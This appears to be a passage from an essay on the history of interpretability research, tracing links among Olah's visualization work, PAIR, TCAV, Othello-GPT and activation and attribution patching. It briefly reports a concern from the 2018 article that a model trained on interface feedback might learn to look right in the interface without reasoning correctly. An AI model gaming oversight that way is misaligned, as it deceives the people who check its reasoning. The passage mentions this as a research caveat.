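Olah's research programme began before Google announced PAIR in July 2017, so PAIR was not its source. According to the Google post that announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the work goes back to 2015, when early attempts to see what networks detect produced psychedelic images. The team released the code as DeepDream. The Distill article's credits trace many of its ideas to Mordvintsev's interface demonstrations of 2015, which already combined feature visualizations, activations and a way to compress them. Olah generalized these in early 2017 and added attribution.

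Display design was part of this research from the beginning, though the chronology shows that PAIR did not start it. Although Mordvintsev came to the work from machine learning, his first contributions were interfaces. Interface design also shaped the method. The team describes the article's attribution between hidden layers as "a prime example" of how attention to interface design makes existing techniques more general.

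The credits list Satyanarayan, Olah and Ian Johnson as jointly responsible for treating the techniques as building blocks. Satyanarayan and Olah developed that idea into a systematic grammar of interfaces and related it to research on both machine learning and human-computer interaction. This is the team's own account, and people who design interfaces have a reason to stress the importance of interfaces. But they wrote it in 2018, before anyone had reason to argue over who influenced circuits research.

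### One employer, two groups

Olah's team and PAIR's founders may have been in contact only because they worked for the same company. An undated biography from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI's *Fernanda Viégas*, describes PAIR as part of Google Brain, the group that also published the 2018 article. The article thanks eight people, including Wattenberg, for detailed feedback. Colleagues often read each other's drafts, so the acknowledgement is weak evidence that he changed the article's ideas.

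The shared employer explains how the contact began better than why it lasted. Wattenberg worked with Anthropic researchers on superposition in 2022, with Neel Nanda on Othello-GPT in 2023, and reviewed an early version of the attribution graph paper in 2025. By then, his collaborators had other employers and could have chosen someone else. The review is weak evidence, since Ameisen and colleagues thank 35 people for reading the draft, including Belinkov. The co-written studies are stronger evidence because their experiments are published, such as the shift from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" in the Othello-GPT work.

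Two groups at Google also apparently developed similar methods separately at about the same time. The 2018 article compares its attribution to channels with TCAV, which attributes a prediction to a learned combination of channels, and describes TCAV as contemporaneous work.

In the article's acknowledgements, the team also thanked Catherine Olsson, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and several others for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. Amodei later led Anthropic, and Olsson worked there on circuits. One proposal in the article would have connected both fields. People could use interpretability interfaces to give feedback on a model's reasons as well as its answers, and developers could train the model on that feedback. The team recognized that a model might learn to look right in the interface without reasoning correctly. The method would need explanations that were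 both true of the network and understandable to the people judging them.

### A history without visualization

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the history of mechanistic interpretability as a split between established language researchers and newcomers, and they leave out visualization research. By 2020 the language researchers' main association had made interpretability a regular part of its conference programme. The newcomers then repeated earlier debates about correlation and causation, and Belinkov complained in 2023 that one of their papers ignored a large body of relevant work from the previous five years.

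The interventions in today's language model research came mainly from language researchers and the theory of causation, more than from visualization research. Language researchers changed a network's hidden activations to study grammar as early as 2018, four years before Othello-GPT. They also supplied most of the background to causal mediation analysis.

But Saphra and Wiegreffe sort researchers into only two groups. They count a paper's lead authors as mechanistic if they entered through that community or its neighbours in AI safety, and as language researchers if they have close ties to that field's interpretability community. Someone like Gehrmann, who built a visual analytics tool for language models, can only count as a language researcher. Their history is also mostly about language. They write that Olah's approach was new and important within computer vision, the field where interface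 designers worked with him most closely, between 2015 and 2020. One reason they don't discuss visualization may be that they cover computer vision mainly to explain where Olah's group came from.

Missing citations don't prove a lack of influence. In his popular 2022 guide, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year on editing facts in language models, an error that Saphra and Wiegreffe correct in a footnote. He classed the technique as mechanistic but the paper as not mechanistic. A newcomer who learned patching from the guide would have used Vig, Gehrmann and Belinkov's idea without knowing about their work.

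### Similar formulas, separate origins

Similar methods and shared co-authors do not prove influence either. The attribution graphs of Summit and of Anthropic have the same name, and the second method does not appear to come from the first. A more difficult example is attribution patching, which circuits researchers use as a cheap substitute for activation patching. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation from the gradient, without running the model again for every change:

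change in y ≈ (a_new − a_old) × ∂y/∂a

Switching the unit off sets a_new to zero, so the estimate is −a × ∂y/∂a. This is the attribution formula from the 2018 article with the sign reversed. For a floppy-ear detector with an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.6, the attribution is 1.2 points of the score, and the estimated effect of switching the detector off is a 1.2-point drop.

Both methods use the simplest approximation in calculus, which treats a curve as a straight line near one point. Anyone who wants to predict the effect of a change from a gradient will arrive at it, so the match doesn't show that one method came from the other. Olah and colleagues said in 2018 that the particular attribution method didn't matter for their purposes, so they hardly claimed it as their own contribution.

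The evidence that researchers joined the fields is stronger when both the idea that moved and the people who moved it can be identified. The first Othello-GPT study is one example. Its researchers describe their maps of the board as a generalization of TCAV, and Viégas and Wattenberg worked on both the study and TCAV. A method for explaining predictions to people thus became a way to intervene on a network's representation of a board. It is also documented that attribution between hidden layers began in the design of an interactive display and became a technique for following influence through a network. Causal mediation analysis shares a lead author with LSTMVis, but there is no similar record of an idea moving between them.

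### Crossing over and joining up

If the fields had joined, researchers in each would depend on the other's results and accept some of the same tests. A few people in a few teams can work in both fields without bringing this about. Without those people, activation patching would probably still have been developed, because Geiger and colleagues applied it in the same year as Vig's team. Circuits researchers would still have read weights, since that approach came from Olah's own group. The Othello-GPT experiments and the interfaces of 2018 are harder to imagine without the people who designed them.

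Techniques now also move in the other direction. Visualization researchers built ConceptViz and DECODE to check the labels given to features in sparse autoencoders, which circuits researchers had developed. LSTMVis and ActiVis could not have relied on circuits research in this way in 2016 or 2017. ConceptViz would have no purpose without sparse autoencoders. Circuits researchers seem to depend less on visualization research, since they can continue their work without ConceptViz.

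Language researchers and the mechanistic newcomers have been slow to combine, even though they have more in common. Both groups study the same models with similar methods. Many language researchers have adopted the label "mechanistic", partly because students and funders want it, and workshops invite speakers from both sides. Yet Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the shared label has not fully unified the groups, and they still tend to prefer different conferences.

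Explainable AI and circuits research also use different tests. TalkTuner comes closest to using both, because its controls change the activations that its readings come from, but its user study mostly recorded participants' feelings. A team could use the same prototype to test prediction. Some participants would see the readings and others would not, and all would predict how the next answer changes when the researchers change the setting.
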